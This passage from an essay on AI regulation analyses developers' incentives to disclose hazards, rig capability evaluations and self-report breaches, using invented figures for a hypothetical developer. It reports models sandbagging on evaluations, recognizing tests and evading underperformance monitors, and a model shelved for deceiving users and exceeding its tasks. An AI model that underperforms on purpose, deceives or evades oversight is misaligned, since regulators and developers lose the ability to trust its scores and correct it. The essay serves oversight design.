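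A fixed schedule can also make finding a hazard less damaging to the developer. Arnold and Llerena cite an argument by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that periodic reporting avoids the incentive to rush assessments just before a release. Finding a hazard three months before a launch, rather than the week before, may avoid a delay. If better timing lowered Fennimore's cost of disclosure from 60 to 40, the penalty needed to make it test would fall from 10 to 6.

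Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that nobody is punished for finding a problem. A government could use these reports to learn how common a problem is, but they would be much less useful for stopping a particular model. Officials and competitors may also guess who reported what, since there are perhaps only ten leading developers.

Minimum testing standards have their own weakness, because companies can stop once they meet them. Polinsky and Shavell give examples from US product law. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test for longer or measure the smoke's toxicity. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A list of dangerous AI abilities may also be out of date within months, whereas a mattress standard can remain useful for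 decades. A developer could also test for every ability on the list but put little effort into the tests.

LawAI's quarterly reports have a similar but smaller gap. Developers would have to include "any determination" that a model has reached, or will probably reach, an ability that could cause a catastrophe. A developer that avoids drawing conclusions has no determination to include, though it would still have to write something about each category of risk.

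### Developers that test anyway

Leading developers still run tests that can stop them from releasing a product. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it would also go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions.

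Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). A company that only wanted to avoid bad news would not have run those tests, or would have ignored the results.

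The decision is weaker evidence about disclosure. OpenAI confirmed it only after the *Journal* reported it earlier the same day, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have announced it unprompted. Paying customers would also have noticed the faults. A developer has commercial reasons to find out before its customers do that an assistant deceives users and exceeds its instructions. Those reasons are much weaker for a hazard that falls on strangers, such as help with making a pathogen. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up an upgrade but kept its main product.

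OpenAI had volunteered another finding a few weeks earlier. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", a threshold for cyberattack ability in its internal safety policy. After more evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. This means that, with the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, which requires stronger safeguards.

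Here the company responded to a first warning by testing more, although a confirmed result would be expensive. But such a rating is partly an advertisement, since a model that can find flaws in well-protected systems is also valuable to the people who defend them. A developer has more to gain from reporting that its model is highly skilled than from reporting that it is deceptive.

OpenAI has also supported making some of this work compulsory. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has also backed California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. These positions are consistent with both a sincere concern about safety and the interest of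 a company that already pays for testing and would like its competitors to pay too.

All these cases come from one company, and in each of them a test took place. Outsiders cannot count the tests that a developer considered and dropped. The record does rule out the prediction that developers will stop looking for bad news once a law requires them to report it, but it is still unknown whether they look less than they otherwise would.

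### When silence looks like bad news

Reputation may explain part of this behavior. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a silent firm earns less as testing becomes more common, because it can less plausibly claim that it didn't test. If 90% of firms in the earlier example tested, instead of half, a silent firm's profit would fall from 7.1 to 4.8, not far above the 4 it would earn after publishing a bad result. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so if all but one publish results for biological risk, customers and journalists are likely to notice the exception.

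A disclosure law can weaken this pressure. If buyers trust every company to publish what it finds, they will assume that a silent company has found nothing, and the profit from not testing rises back to 9. Fennimore could truthfully say that it knows of no biological risk and that the law would have made it report one. If the law also required each company to state which tests it ran, that claim would be much less reassuring.

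Customers can also reward a good result. A business choosing an AI agent to handle its payments might well pay more for one with good test results. Fennimore's test has an 80% chance of finding nothing. If a published clean result brings in G million in extra profit, testing with disclosure costs 14 − 0.8G, which is less than the cost of not testing when G exceeds 12.5.

Insurers could turn that preference into a requirement. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers evaluate AI systems, or require evaluations, and use the scores to set premiums. It cites surveys in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance tailored to frontier AI, and about 60% had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors. For now, though, most of the risk falls under ordinary policies whose premiums don't account for it, so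 a developer that skips a test seldom makes its customers' insurance more expensive.

Customers also mainly demand protection against losses they would bear themselves. Trout and colleagues expect that covering catastrophes such as biological attacks or loss of control will require purpose-built institutions, perhaps including a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers. Such an insurer would have a reason to ask for tests that ordinary customers don't ask for, including tests of models that a developer keeps for its own staff. Customers who have never heard of such a model can't infer anything from the developer's silence about it.

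## Evaluations that understate what a model can do

A developer that runs a required test still decides how hard to try to bring out the model's abilities. In a test of dangerous abilities, a high score brings delays, extra safeguards and official attention, so the developer benefits from a low one. A score that understates the model's abilities may leave the authority worse off than having no score, because its officials may rely on it.

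### Four causes of a low score

An evaluation can understate a model's ability even when the developer runs it honestly. Suppose a model can complete half of all tasks of a certain kind, and its developer's duties increase once it scores 40%. On a test of twenty such tasks, the model will score below 40% about 13% of the time by chance. The tasks may also be a poor measure of the real danger.

Safeguards make a model's abilities harder to measure. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will fail questions it could have answered. In some of its tests, OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which makes the score an upper estimate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a more complicated version of the problem, which outsiders faced when they tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's filters kept flagged prompts from reaching the model. Testers who connected their own software got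 a refusal. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and only a separate log recorded the switch. The testers had to decide for themselves whether to count a blocked question as a failure.

Weak elicitation also lowers scores. A model that solves a task on one attempt in ten scores 10% if the evaluator allows one attempt, but 65% if the evaluator allows ten and counts a single success as a pass. Evaluators can't know in advance how much effort is enough, and a small team with a deadline may stop early without meaning to mislead anyone.

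A developer can also produce a low score on purpose. It might limit the testing effort, report only the worst of several runs, or give the evaluators a weaker version of the model than its own staff use.

Finally, the model itself may deliberately underperform. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists this among the ways a model could game its evaluation. A model that hid its ability could escape the extra scrutiny that rules such as the EU AI Act apply to highly capable models, and it might mislead the developer as much as the regulator.

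*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance, whether the developer arranges it or the model produces it. From outside, all four causes can look identical, because each can leave the same record, such as a score of 8% of tasks solved. Since honest tests often understate ability, a dishonest developer can plausibly say that the tasks were hard or that its staff ran out of time, and an investigator who has only the score can't prove otherwise.

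### What a low score is worth

The harsher the consequences of a high score, the more money a developer saves by testing badly. Suppose Fennimore thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model can give serious help with a biological weapon. To use invented figures, a thorough test costs $5 million and has a 90% chance of finding the ability if the model has it. A test that takes an afternoon costs $1 million and has a 30% chance. If the test misses the ability, Fennimore loses an average of $20 million to lawsuits and repairs. If the test finds it, the model is over the threshold, and the delay and safeguards cost $60 million.

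| Cost of crossing the threshold | Expected cost with a thorough test | Expected cost with a weak test | Saving from the weak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19.5 | 12.5 | 7 |
| 60 | 33 | 17 | 16 |
| 120 | 60 | 26 | 34 |

The saving from the weak test is

k + h × d × (T − U)

where k is the extra cost of the thorough test, h is the chance that the ability is there, and d is how much likelier the thorough test is to find it. T is the cost of crossing the threshold and U is the cost of missing the ability. Only T changes between the rows. When the legislature doubles it from 60 to 120, the reward for a weak test more than doubles, and so does the expected penalty needed to offset it.

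A single threshold also lets a developer gain a lot by lowering a score by a few points. If the threshold is 50% and the model would score 52% in an honest test, lowering the score by three points saves Fennimore the whole 60. If the law instead added duties in four steps costing 15 each, the same reduction would save at most 15. A developer could still gain by hiding a large ability, but would gain less by slightly lowering a score.

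Some models appear to respond to similar incentives. *Propensities Please* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model answered ordinary data-analysis questions. In one condition, each question came with a note saying that the task stood in for a dangerous ability and that a high score would be treated as a sign that the model could sabotage research. The model sandbagged on 43% of the questions. The experimenters then trained it further on artificial documents, which taught it that the evaluation was real and that high performance would be penalized. Sandbagging rose to 96%. The experimenters created this incentive deliberately, so the figures don't show how often a model would underperform in a normal test. But they suggest that publicizing harsh consequences for capable models could make the models' scores less reliable, even when the developer is honest.

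### Can models recognize a test?

A model that underperforms only on tests has to be able to tell them from ordinary use, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in twelve models in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed the records to each model and asked up to five questions about whether each record came from a test.

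The main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen example of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. The strongest models on sale now are newer than any of the twelve.

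Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unprompted. But their method assumes that the models answer honestly. A model inclined to hide its abilities might also hide its ability to spot tests, and the researchers did not check for that.

Some models' written reasoning includes remarks that they seem to be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for strategic deception. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort, the figure was 50.6%. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Apollo also had only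 three days to test the model.

Evidence is mixed on whether this awareness changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Schoen and colleagues that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues found that such changes had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had only modest effects on its behavior so far.

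Most of these studies test whether a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, not whether it hides an ability, and a model can do either without the other. Still, a model's recognizing a test can be enough to make the test less useful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

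### How well evaluators detect underperformance

The best direct evidence comes from a contest described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless a hidden condition was met, which let the red team confirm that they still had the ability. The other three were honest but had harmless quirks. A blue team, acting as evaluators, had to tell the two groups apart.

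In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three honest ones as sandbagging. In the second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly, compared with an average of two and a half from tossing a coin for each model.

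Removing the underperformance was much easier than diagnosing it. Training on a single correct example from the test restored full performance in both sandbagging models. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

The contest used only five models, and the two that sandbagged came from the same base model. The red team also trained them directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms for its own reasons could be harder to restore to full performance.

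The false accusations matter for the law as much as the missed model. Suppose 100 evaluations understated an ability, and developers rigged ten of them. An investigator who recognizes 80% of the rigged tests and wrongly accuses 20% of the honest developers will accuse 26 developers, 18 of them innocent, so a prosecutor would need evidence besides the pattern of scores.

Reading a model's reasoning may not supply that evidence. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could underperform on evaluations without alerting monitors designed to detect underperformance. Transformer quotes the company's admission that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and is "very worried" that Astra is already sandbagging on safety tasks. The system card reports that the UK institute saw no sabotage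 of AI safety research when it tested Astra without prompting it to misbehave, but the monitors' limitations make this result less reassuring.

A regulator that sees only scores has even less to go on. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test for this situation. It models an evaluation as a series of tasks in which a system risks being shut down or retrained if it looks too dangerous. The test then checks the sequence of results for signs that the system was trying to avoid that outcome. Because the test relies on a simplified mathematical model, officials couldn't yet use it to accuse a company.

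Auditors can't give a firm guarantee either. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance and judge that the top two aren't yet feasible. An auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

### What the existing rules forbid

Current integrity rules mainly punish false statements. SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It doesn't require proof that the developer knew the statement was false, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Kodama and Chen show that the law's penalty clause covers prohibited statements only when a large developer makes them.

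Violations of the FRONTIER Act would be harder to prove. Under the bill's text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, a developer could not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" or convey a false impression about the required subjects in the report that accompanies a new model. Those subjects include its risk assessments and their results. The bill has the same exemption for good faith and reasonableness. That exemption matters in California, where an innocent mistake might otherwise be a violation, but it adds little to the federal bill because a developer that knows its statement is inaccurate will seldom be able to show good faith.

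Both rules apply poorly to a rigged evaluation. Suppose Fennimore wants a low score, so it gives its model only one attempt per task and accurately reports that the model solved 8% of the tasks. If the report implies that the model is weak, a prosecutor could argue that it is misleading or conveys a false impression. Fennimore would reply that it reported what it measured. The prosecutor's argument would be stronger if the report also said that the model "lacks" the ability, so careful lawyers will delete that sentence.

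The federal ban also covers only one kind of document, which excludes incident reports and the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. For very large developers, the bill has a stricter rule for the reports they send to the Commerce Department after a licensed verifier assesses them. A material misrepresentation or omission in those reports could cost up to $1 million a day, with no need to prove knowledge and no exemption for good faith. So an honest mistake in one of those reports could be punishable, while a careless misstatement in the company's public report would not be.

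More usefully, the Under Secretary of Commerce could order a new assessment of a very large developer to reproduce or validate earlier findings. A repeat test can show that an earlier score was too low without anyone having to prove why.

The EU's Code of Practice calls for elicitation that minimizes the risk of understating a model's abilities, including the risk that the model deceives its evaluators. The elicitation should also match what people likely to misuse the model could manage. Kodama and Chen add that evaluators should have adequate computation, staff and engineering help, and that developers should normally engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model. These standards make it possible to identify a weak test without establishing intent, but they are vague, and people could easily disagree about what counts as "adequate". The Code is also voluntary, although a company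 that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way.

### The Volkswagen comparison

The best-known case of a company rigging an official test is Volkswagen's. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the government's laboratory test. The emissions controls worked fully only during the test, and on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide.

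The laboratory readings were accurate, but Volkswagen had installed software that changed how the car behaved during testing, and it left that software out of its applications for approval. An AI developer that rigs an evaluation and truthfully reports the score would be doing much the same.

Outsiders exposed the cheating almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, expected American diesels to be clean enough to serve as an example to Europe. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three of them with portable measuring equipment. The engineers reported in May 2014 that the two Volkswagens exceeded the emissions limit by up to 35 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. When regulators asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for an update that didn't solve the problem. It confessed in September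 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without a proper answer.

In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, or roughly $7,300 for each affected US car. It had already agreed in a separate settlement to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly on buying back or repairing cars. American courts sent two employees to prison.

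Volkswagen kept the software in its cars for years even though the law allowed civil penalties of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the first 482,000 cars that the Environmental Protection Agency identified. A company that doesn't expect anyone to test its cars on the road has little reason to worry about the size of the fine.

Once the evidence existed, the way US law defines the offense did help the agency. The law bans *defeat devices*, meaning parts or software that weaken emissions controls in normal driving. It also requires manufacturers to disclose and justify any feature that changes how the controls work. The agency could therefore build its case on the undisclosed software, without having to show that the extra pollution had made anyone ill.

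AI differs from the Volkswagen case in several ways, most of which favor the developer. Anyone could buy a Volkswagen, and the company couldn't alter the car on the day of the test. Most leading AI models run on computers that the developer controls, so it can change a model overnight or keep it entirely in-house. Emissions have a physical unit and a legal limit, but nobody can directly measure a model's true ability. Ordinary driving produced the pollution that the laboratory tests had missed, whereas ordinary use of a chatbot may never reveal a dangerous skill. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote the software that recognized the test, while a model might learn to recognize tests without anyone at the company intending it.

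Regulators also put pressure on Volkswagen before any court had ruled, by withholding the approval it needed to sell its next car models. AI officials mostly lack this power.

### Building an evaluation-integrity offense

An *evaluation-integrity offense* consists of corrupting, weakening or misreporting an evaluation, whatever the model's real risk. Like the ban on defeat devices, it does not require the authority to prove actual danger. This matters because rigging the evaluation may have destroyed the best evidence of whether the model was dangerous.

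The offense should not forbid every difference between the tested model and the model in use, since some are legitimate. Claude Fable 5 is an example of where the law could draw the line. When it launched in June 2026, the model had a safeguard that made it less helpful for developing frontier language models, and users could not tell when the safeguard was active. Anthropic's system card, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, disclosed the safeguard and described its effects outside that field as minimal. After a backlash, Anthropic told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff," and said it would make the safeguard visible.

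Nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted to fool evaluators, and it had publicly disclosed that the safeguard existed. But an outsider measuring how well the model could do AI research might have recorded a low score without knowing why. A good rule would let developers limit their models as they like, as long as they tell evaluators about each limit and give them a version without it when the test requires one.

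A sensible offense would grade the forbidden acts by how much they mislead the authority and by the developer's state of mind.

| Conduct | State of mind to prove | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an incomplete record of a test | None | Modest daily fine until the developer completes it |
| Carelessly testing with less effort than the law requires | Negligence | Order to repeat the test, and a small fine |
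| Reporting a score without mentioning known signs that the model underperformed | Knowledge or recklessness | Heavy fine |
| Giving evaluators a weaker version of the model without telling them | Knowledge or recklessness | Heavy fine |
| Limiting effort or selecting runs to obtain a low score | Purpose | Heavy fine |
| Destroying or falsifying test records | Knowledge | Heaviest fine, and personal liability for those responsible |

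*Recklessness* here means being aware of a serious risk that the result will mislead and going ahead anyway. If the law penalized only companies that knew the result would mislead, a company could protect itself by keeping the people who sign its reports from ever speaking to the people who run its tests.

A developer's purpose is the hardest thing to prove, so the offense depends on requiring developers to record how hard they tried to elicit a model's capabilities. For each test, the developer would record the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the tools, the number of attempts, the computation used and the staff hours. It would list every run, including abandoned ones, with the reason for each decision to stop.

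Such a record lets an investigator compare how much effort a developer put into different tests. If Fennimore spends three weeks and a hundred attempts per problem on the coding results in its advertisements, but one afternoon and one attempt on its biology test, it needs to explain the difference. The comparison is better evidence than the biology score, but it isn't conclusive, because biology tests need scarce specialists while coding tests can run automatically.

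The penalty for destroying a record of effort has to exceed the penalty for the worst offense the record could prove, or a guilty developer will have a reason to destroy it. The FRONTIER Act falls short because its daily fine doesn't seem to cover the duty to keep assessments. It also doesn't explicitly require the supporting materials a developer keeps to include a record of effort.

Underperformance by the model itself needs separate treatment. Punishing a developer for model behavior it couldn't detect would only deter testing. The developer should be liable if it trained the model to underperform, or if it saw warning signs and reported the score without mentioning them. Otherwise it should have to tell the authority that the score may be too low and try to restore full performance. The contest that Taylor and colleagues ran supports this approach, because the evaluators were poor at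 identifying which models were sandbagging, but a little training stopped those models from underperforming.

If officials treated every suspect score as proof of a dangerous model, developers would stop looking for signs that a test had understated what a model can do. Officials would do better to treat such a score as unresolved. While the developer tested again, it would not get the benefits of a low score or face the full consequences of a high one.

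### Setting the penalty

To deter a developer from rigging a test, the expected penalty has to exceed what the developer saves by avoiding an honest bad result. Fennimore saves $16 million by using the weak test when crossing the threshold costs $60 million. If the authority can prove one in ten such cases, the fine has to be more than $160 million.

A developer that has already discovered the ability in private has more to gain. Crossing the threshold would cost it $60 million and leaving the hazard alone would cost $20 million, so rigging the official test saves it $40 million. If the chance of being fined is 10%, the fine has to be above $400 million to deter this. SB 53's cap of $1 million is far below the fine needed in either case. Under the FRONTIER Act, a false report that stood for 300 days could cost $300 million if a court counted each day as a violation. The expected penalty would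 then be $30 million, which is enough to deter a developer from running a weak test but not from hiding an ability it has already found.

An authority that could order repeat tests might prove half of these cases instead of a tenth. The necessary fines would then fall to $32 million and $80 million, which courts would be much more willing to impose.

The fine also has to be set relative to the others. Rigging a test should carry a larger fine than openly omitting it, because a rigged test gives officials false confidence. Running a poor test and describing it honestly should carry a smaller fine than omitting it. Otherwise, a developer with few biologists would do better to omit a biology test than to run a poor one and report it.

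### The risk of punishing honest error

Heavy fines for bad tests could discourage the evaluations that regulators most need, because new and difficult tests are the most likely to go wrong. Suppose the authority investigates one test in ten, and of those it investigates, it wrongly clears 20% of the rigged tests and wrongly condemns 20% of the honest ones. By the formula from Polinsky and Shavell, these errors reduce the fine's deterrent effect to 60% of what it would otherwise be, so the fine must be about $267 million to cancel the $16 million saved by rigging a test. An honest developer then expects to lose $5.3 million in mistaken fines on every test it runs.

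Penalizing a developer when a test understates what its model can do is unfair if the test was required. If the test is optional, the penalty may deter the developer from running it. Fennimore, for example, won't run a new kind of biology test that would prevent $3 million in accident losses if it expects the test to add more than that in penalties.

The authority can reduce this problem by agreeing with the developer in advance on how much effort a test will involve. Fennimore would file a plan stating how many attempts, tools and staff hours it intends to use. If it followed an accepted plan, officials could not later condemn the test as too weak, although they could still punish lies about it. Suppose this reduced wrongful findings from 20% to 5%. The necessary fine would fall to about $213 million and the expected loss from an honest test to about $1.1 million, so Fennimore would run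 the biology test.

A developer can propose a plan that requires too little and then follow it. Officials need the expertise to reject such plans, and elicitation methods improve so quickly that effort that was adequate last year may not be now. The law could exempt purely exploratory tests from any minimum level of effort, as long as the developer doesn't cite them as evidence that a model is safe.

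Developers also need protection when they correct earlier results. Six months after filing its results, a team may find a better way to draw out a model's abilities and discover that the model can score twice as high as the team reported. If officials treat the new score as an admission that the team rigged the old test, the team has a strong reason not to try the better method, or not to mention it. The law should treat the higher score as new information about the model unless records show that the developer knew at the time that the reported score was too low.

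## When reporting one's own breach pays

A developer sometimes discovers its own breach before anyone else does. Its staff may realize that a score they filed was too low, or that one of their AI models had unauthorized access to someone else's network for a weekend. *Self-reporting* means telling the authority about a breach or incident before the authority finds it. Even where the law requires a report, a company can compare what it would lose by reporting with what it can expect to lose by staying silent.

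An authority can make reporting a breach cheaper than staying silent by reducing the fine for companies that come forward. But the reduction also lowers the fine a company can expect when it decides whether to commit the breach, and economists disagree about how much that matters.

### The charge that brings out a report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to Becker's theory of enforcement. Let S be the fine for a breach that the authority discovers, p the chance that it does so, and r the charge for a breach that the company reports. A silent company expects to pay pS, so it reports if

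r ≤ pS

If the fine for a breach is $300 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, a company that stays silent expects to lose $30 million. If a company that reports its own breach is charged $29 million instead, it does better to report. A company deciding whether to commit the breach then expects to lose $29 million rather than $30 million, so the breach is hardly more attractive than before.

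Suppose the authority oversees 100 companies, 20 of them in breach, and examines 10% of all companies. Without self-reporting, it examines ten, catches two offenders on average and collects $600 million. If it charges companies that report themselves just under $30 million each, all 20 offenders report and pay almost the same total. The authority then examines only eight of the remaining 80 companies. Kaplow and Shavell proved that for any enforcement scheme without self-reporting, there is one with self-reporting that produces the same behavior at lower enforcement cost. Besides saving two examinations, an AI regulator would learn of 20 breaches instead of two.

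Companies that fear large losses may pay more than pS to avoid the risk. But the limit is lower if the authority sometimes misses a breach when it examines a company. If it misses one in five, the expected penalty for staying silent is only 0.1 × 0.8 × 300 = $24 million.

Reports also cost something to handle. The authority has to process a payment from every offender, when previously it dealt only with those it caught. If an examination costs c and handling a payment costs d, Kaplow and Shavell's saving for each offender is

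pc − (1 − p)d

When a breach has a 10% chance of being discovered, self-reporting saves money only if handling a payment costs less than a ninth as much as an examination. Malik studied the same trade-off for pollution in 1993. *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) summarizes his result as showing that self-reporting lowers the cost of auditing but raises the cost of punishment, so it is worthwhile only if the saving is larger than the added cost. Because there are so few leading AI developers, handling costs should seldom determine whether self-reporting is worthwhile.

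The saving also depends on how the authority looks for breaches. If a hospital knows that an AI agent broke into its records but not whose agent it was, one confession ends the search. But a police officer watching for speeding drivers has to stay at the roadside no matter how many drivers confess in advance.

The penalty reduction for self-reporting should shrink as evidence builds up, since a company that confesses the day before an indictment gives the authority very little. The reduction needed to prompt a company to report also shrinks. It equals (1 − p)S, which is $270 million when the chance of discovery, p, is 10% and $60 million when investigators have enough evidence to raise it to 80%.

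### Whom to inspect when some companies confess

Kaplow and Shavell extended their theory to breaches of different seriousness, where a company might confess to a small breach to hide a large one. Their solution is to inspect a company less often the more serious the breach it admits.

Suppose the charge is $12 million for reporting a minor breach and $30 million for reporting a severe one, and a company that lies can lose $300 million in all. The authority examines 10% of the companies that report no breach, 6.25% of those that admit a minor one and none that admit a severe one. A company that has committed a severe breach then faces the same expected cost whatever it files:

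| What the company reports | Charge | Expected further penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breach | 0 | 10% × 300 = 30 | 30 |
| A minor breach | 12 | 6.25% × 288 = 18 | 30 |
| The severe breach | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The developer therefore gains nothing by lying, and a slightly lower charge for the severe breach would make honesty cheaper than lying. An authority does nearly the opposite if it concentrates on companies that have already supplied evidence against themselves.

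An AI regulator couldn't follow the inspection rule literally. In Kaplow and Shavell's theory, officials inspect a company only to decide what it owes, but a regulator that hears of a severe breach will want to find out whether the AI model is still dangerous. It can inspect the company without removing the incentive to report, provided the inspection doesn't lead to a second fine for what the company has already admitted.

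The authority must also keep examining companies that report nothing. If it stops, the chance of discovery falls to zero and the next offender has no reason to confess. When the scheme works perfectly, these examinations never catch anyone, because every offender has already confessed, so a budget office might mistake them for wasted money.

### Earlier repairs and less concealment

Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that reporting has another benefit, which is that identifying a toxic spill early may help to limit its effects. For a continuing breach, this could be worth far more than the saved examinations. Suppose a faulty safeguard causes $2 million of harm a month. The harm is $24 million if the company stays silent and the fault remains for a year, but only $2 million if the company reports the fault and repairs it after one month.

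An authority might therefore accept a charge well below pS so that companies less likely to be found out also report. Suppose the fine is $300 million, and half the offenders face a 10% chance of discovery and the other half 5%. A charge of $29 million leads only the first half to report. A charge of $14 million leads both halves to report, but it also roughly halves what companies in the first half can expect to lose by committing the breach. Deterrence stays the same for everyone only if the authority can match the charge to each company's chance of discovery.

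Kaplow and Shavell give this difference as one reason why some offenders never come forward. Other offenders may underestimate the fine or the risk, or not know that they have broken a rule. Often the authority offers too small a reduction in the penalty. Kaplow and Shavell thought existing reductions were frequently modest even where the chance of punishment was well below 100%.

Reporting can also save money that companies would otherwise spend on hiding breaches. In the earlier example with a fine of $500 million, Fennimore could spend $25 million on concealment and cut the expected cost of silence from $50 million to $35 million, including that spending. If the authority charged just under $35 million for a reported breach, Fennimore would report it and be about as well off as before. The authority would collect almost $35 million instead of an expected $10 million, and Fennimore would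 not spend $25 million on shell companies.

Fennimore has to receive the offer before it pays for the concealment. Once it has spent the $25 million, staying silent costs only a further $10 million, so it would confess only if the charge were below $10 million. An authority that announces its discount early can therefore charge more for a confession than one that makes an offer later.

### Costs that forgiveness does not remove

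So far, the only cost of reporting a breach has been the charge. Now let L be the collateral cost, such as lawsuits and lost customers, and suppose it is the same whether the company reports the breach or the authority discovers it.

Reporting then costs r + L, and silence costs p(S + L). The company reports only if

r < pS − (1 − p)L

The last term is there because a company that reports its breach is certain to bear the collateral cost, while one that stays silent bears it only if the authority finds out. As an illustration, not an estimate, suppose the fine is $300 million and the collateral cost is $70 million.

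| Chance of discovery | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting with the whole fine forgiven | Limit on the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 | 70 | −33 |
| 19% | 70.3 | 70 | 0.3 |
| 40% | 148 | 70 | 78 |

If the chance of discovery is 10%, even full forgiveness won't persuade the company to report. The authority would have to pay it more than $33 million, and Motta and Polo consider rewards for companies that have formed a cartel politically unfeasible in general. If the chance is 40%, the authority can charge the company up to $78 million and still receive the report.

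Full forgiveness works only if p is greater than L / (S + L), or about 19% in this example. An authority that can't raise the chance of discovery above 10% would need either a fine for silence above $630 million or a collateral cost below about $33 million.

In California, a developer that conceals an incident showing a breach of its own safety framework might owe only $2 million. If the collateral cost were $70 million, waiving that penalty would give the developer a financial reason to report only if the chance of discovery was above 97%.

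The collateral cost may depend on how the breach becomes known. Suppose confidential reporting cuts it to $20 million, while a company that the authority catches still loses $70 million. At a 10% chance of discovery, silence costs $37 million on average, so the authority can set a penalty of up to $17 million for a reported breach. Public anger at concealment helps less. Even if it raises the collateral cost of being caught to $200 million, silence costs only $50 million on average, which is less than the $70 million that an openly reported breach costs.

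### Evidence from cartels

The richest evidence on self-reporting comes from cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. As Motta and Polo recount, the US government has let some companies that report their cartels escape criminal sanctions since 1978. In 1993 it extended the offer to companies that come forward during an investigation, as long as officials can't yet prove the case. Only the first company to report can benefit. The European Union's 1996 rules reduced fines by 75% to 100% for companies that confessed before an inquiry began, and by less for those that confessed afterwards.

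*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) examined all the indictments and information reports issued in US cartel cases over 20 years and found patterns consistent with leniency improving detection and deterrence. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that discoveries rose immediately after the 1993 change and then fell back to their earlier level. The result held when Miller allowed for changes in the economy, the enforcement budget and the size of fines.

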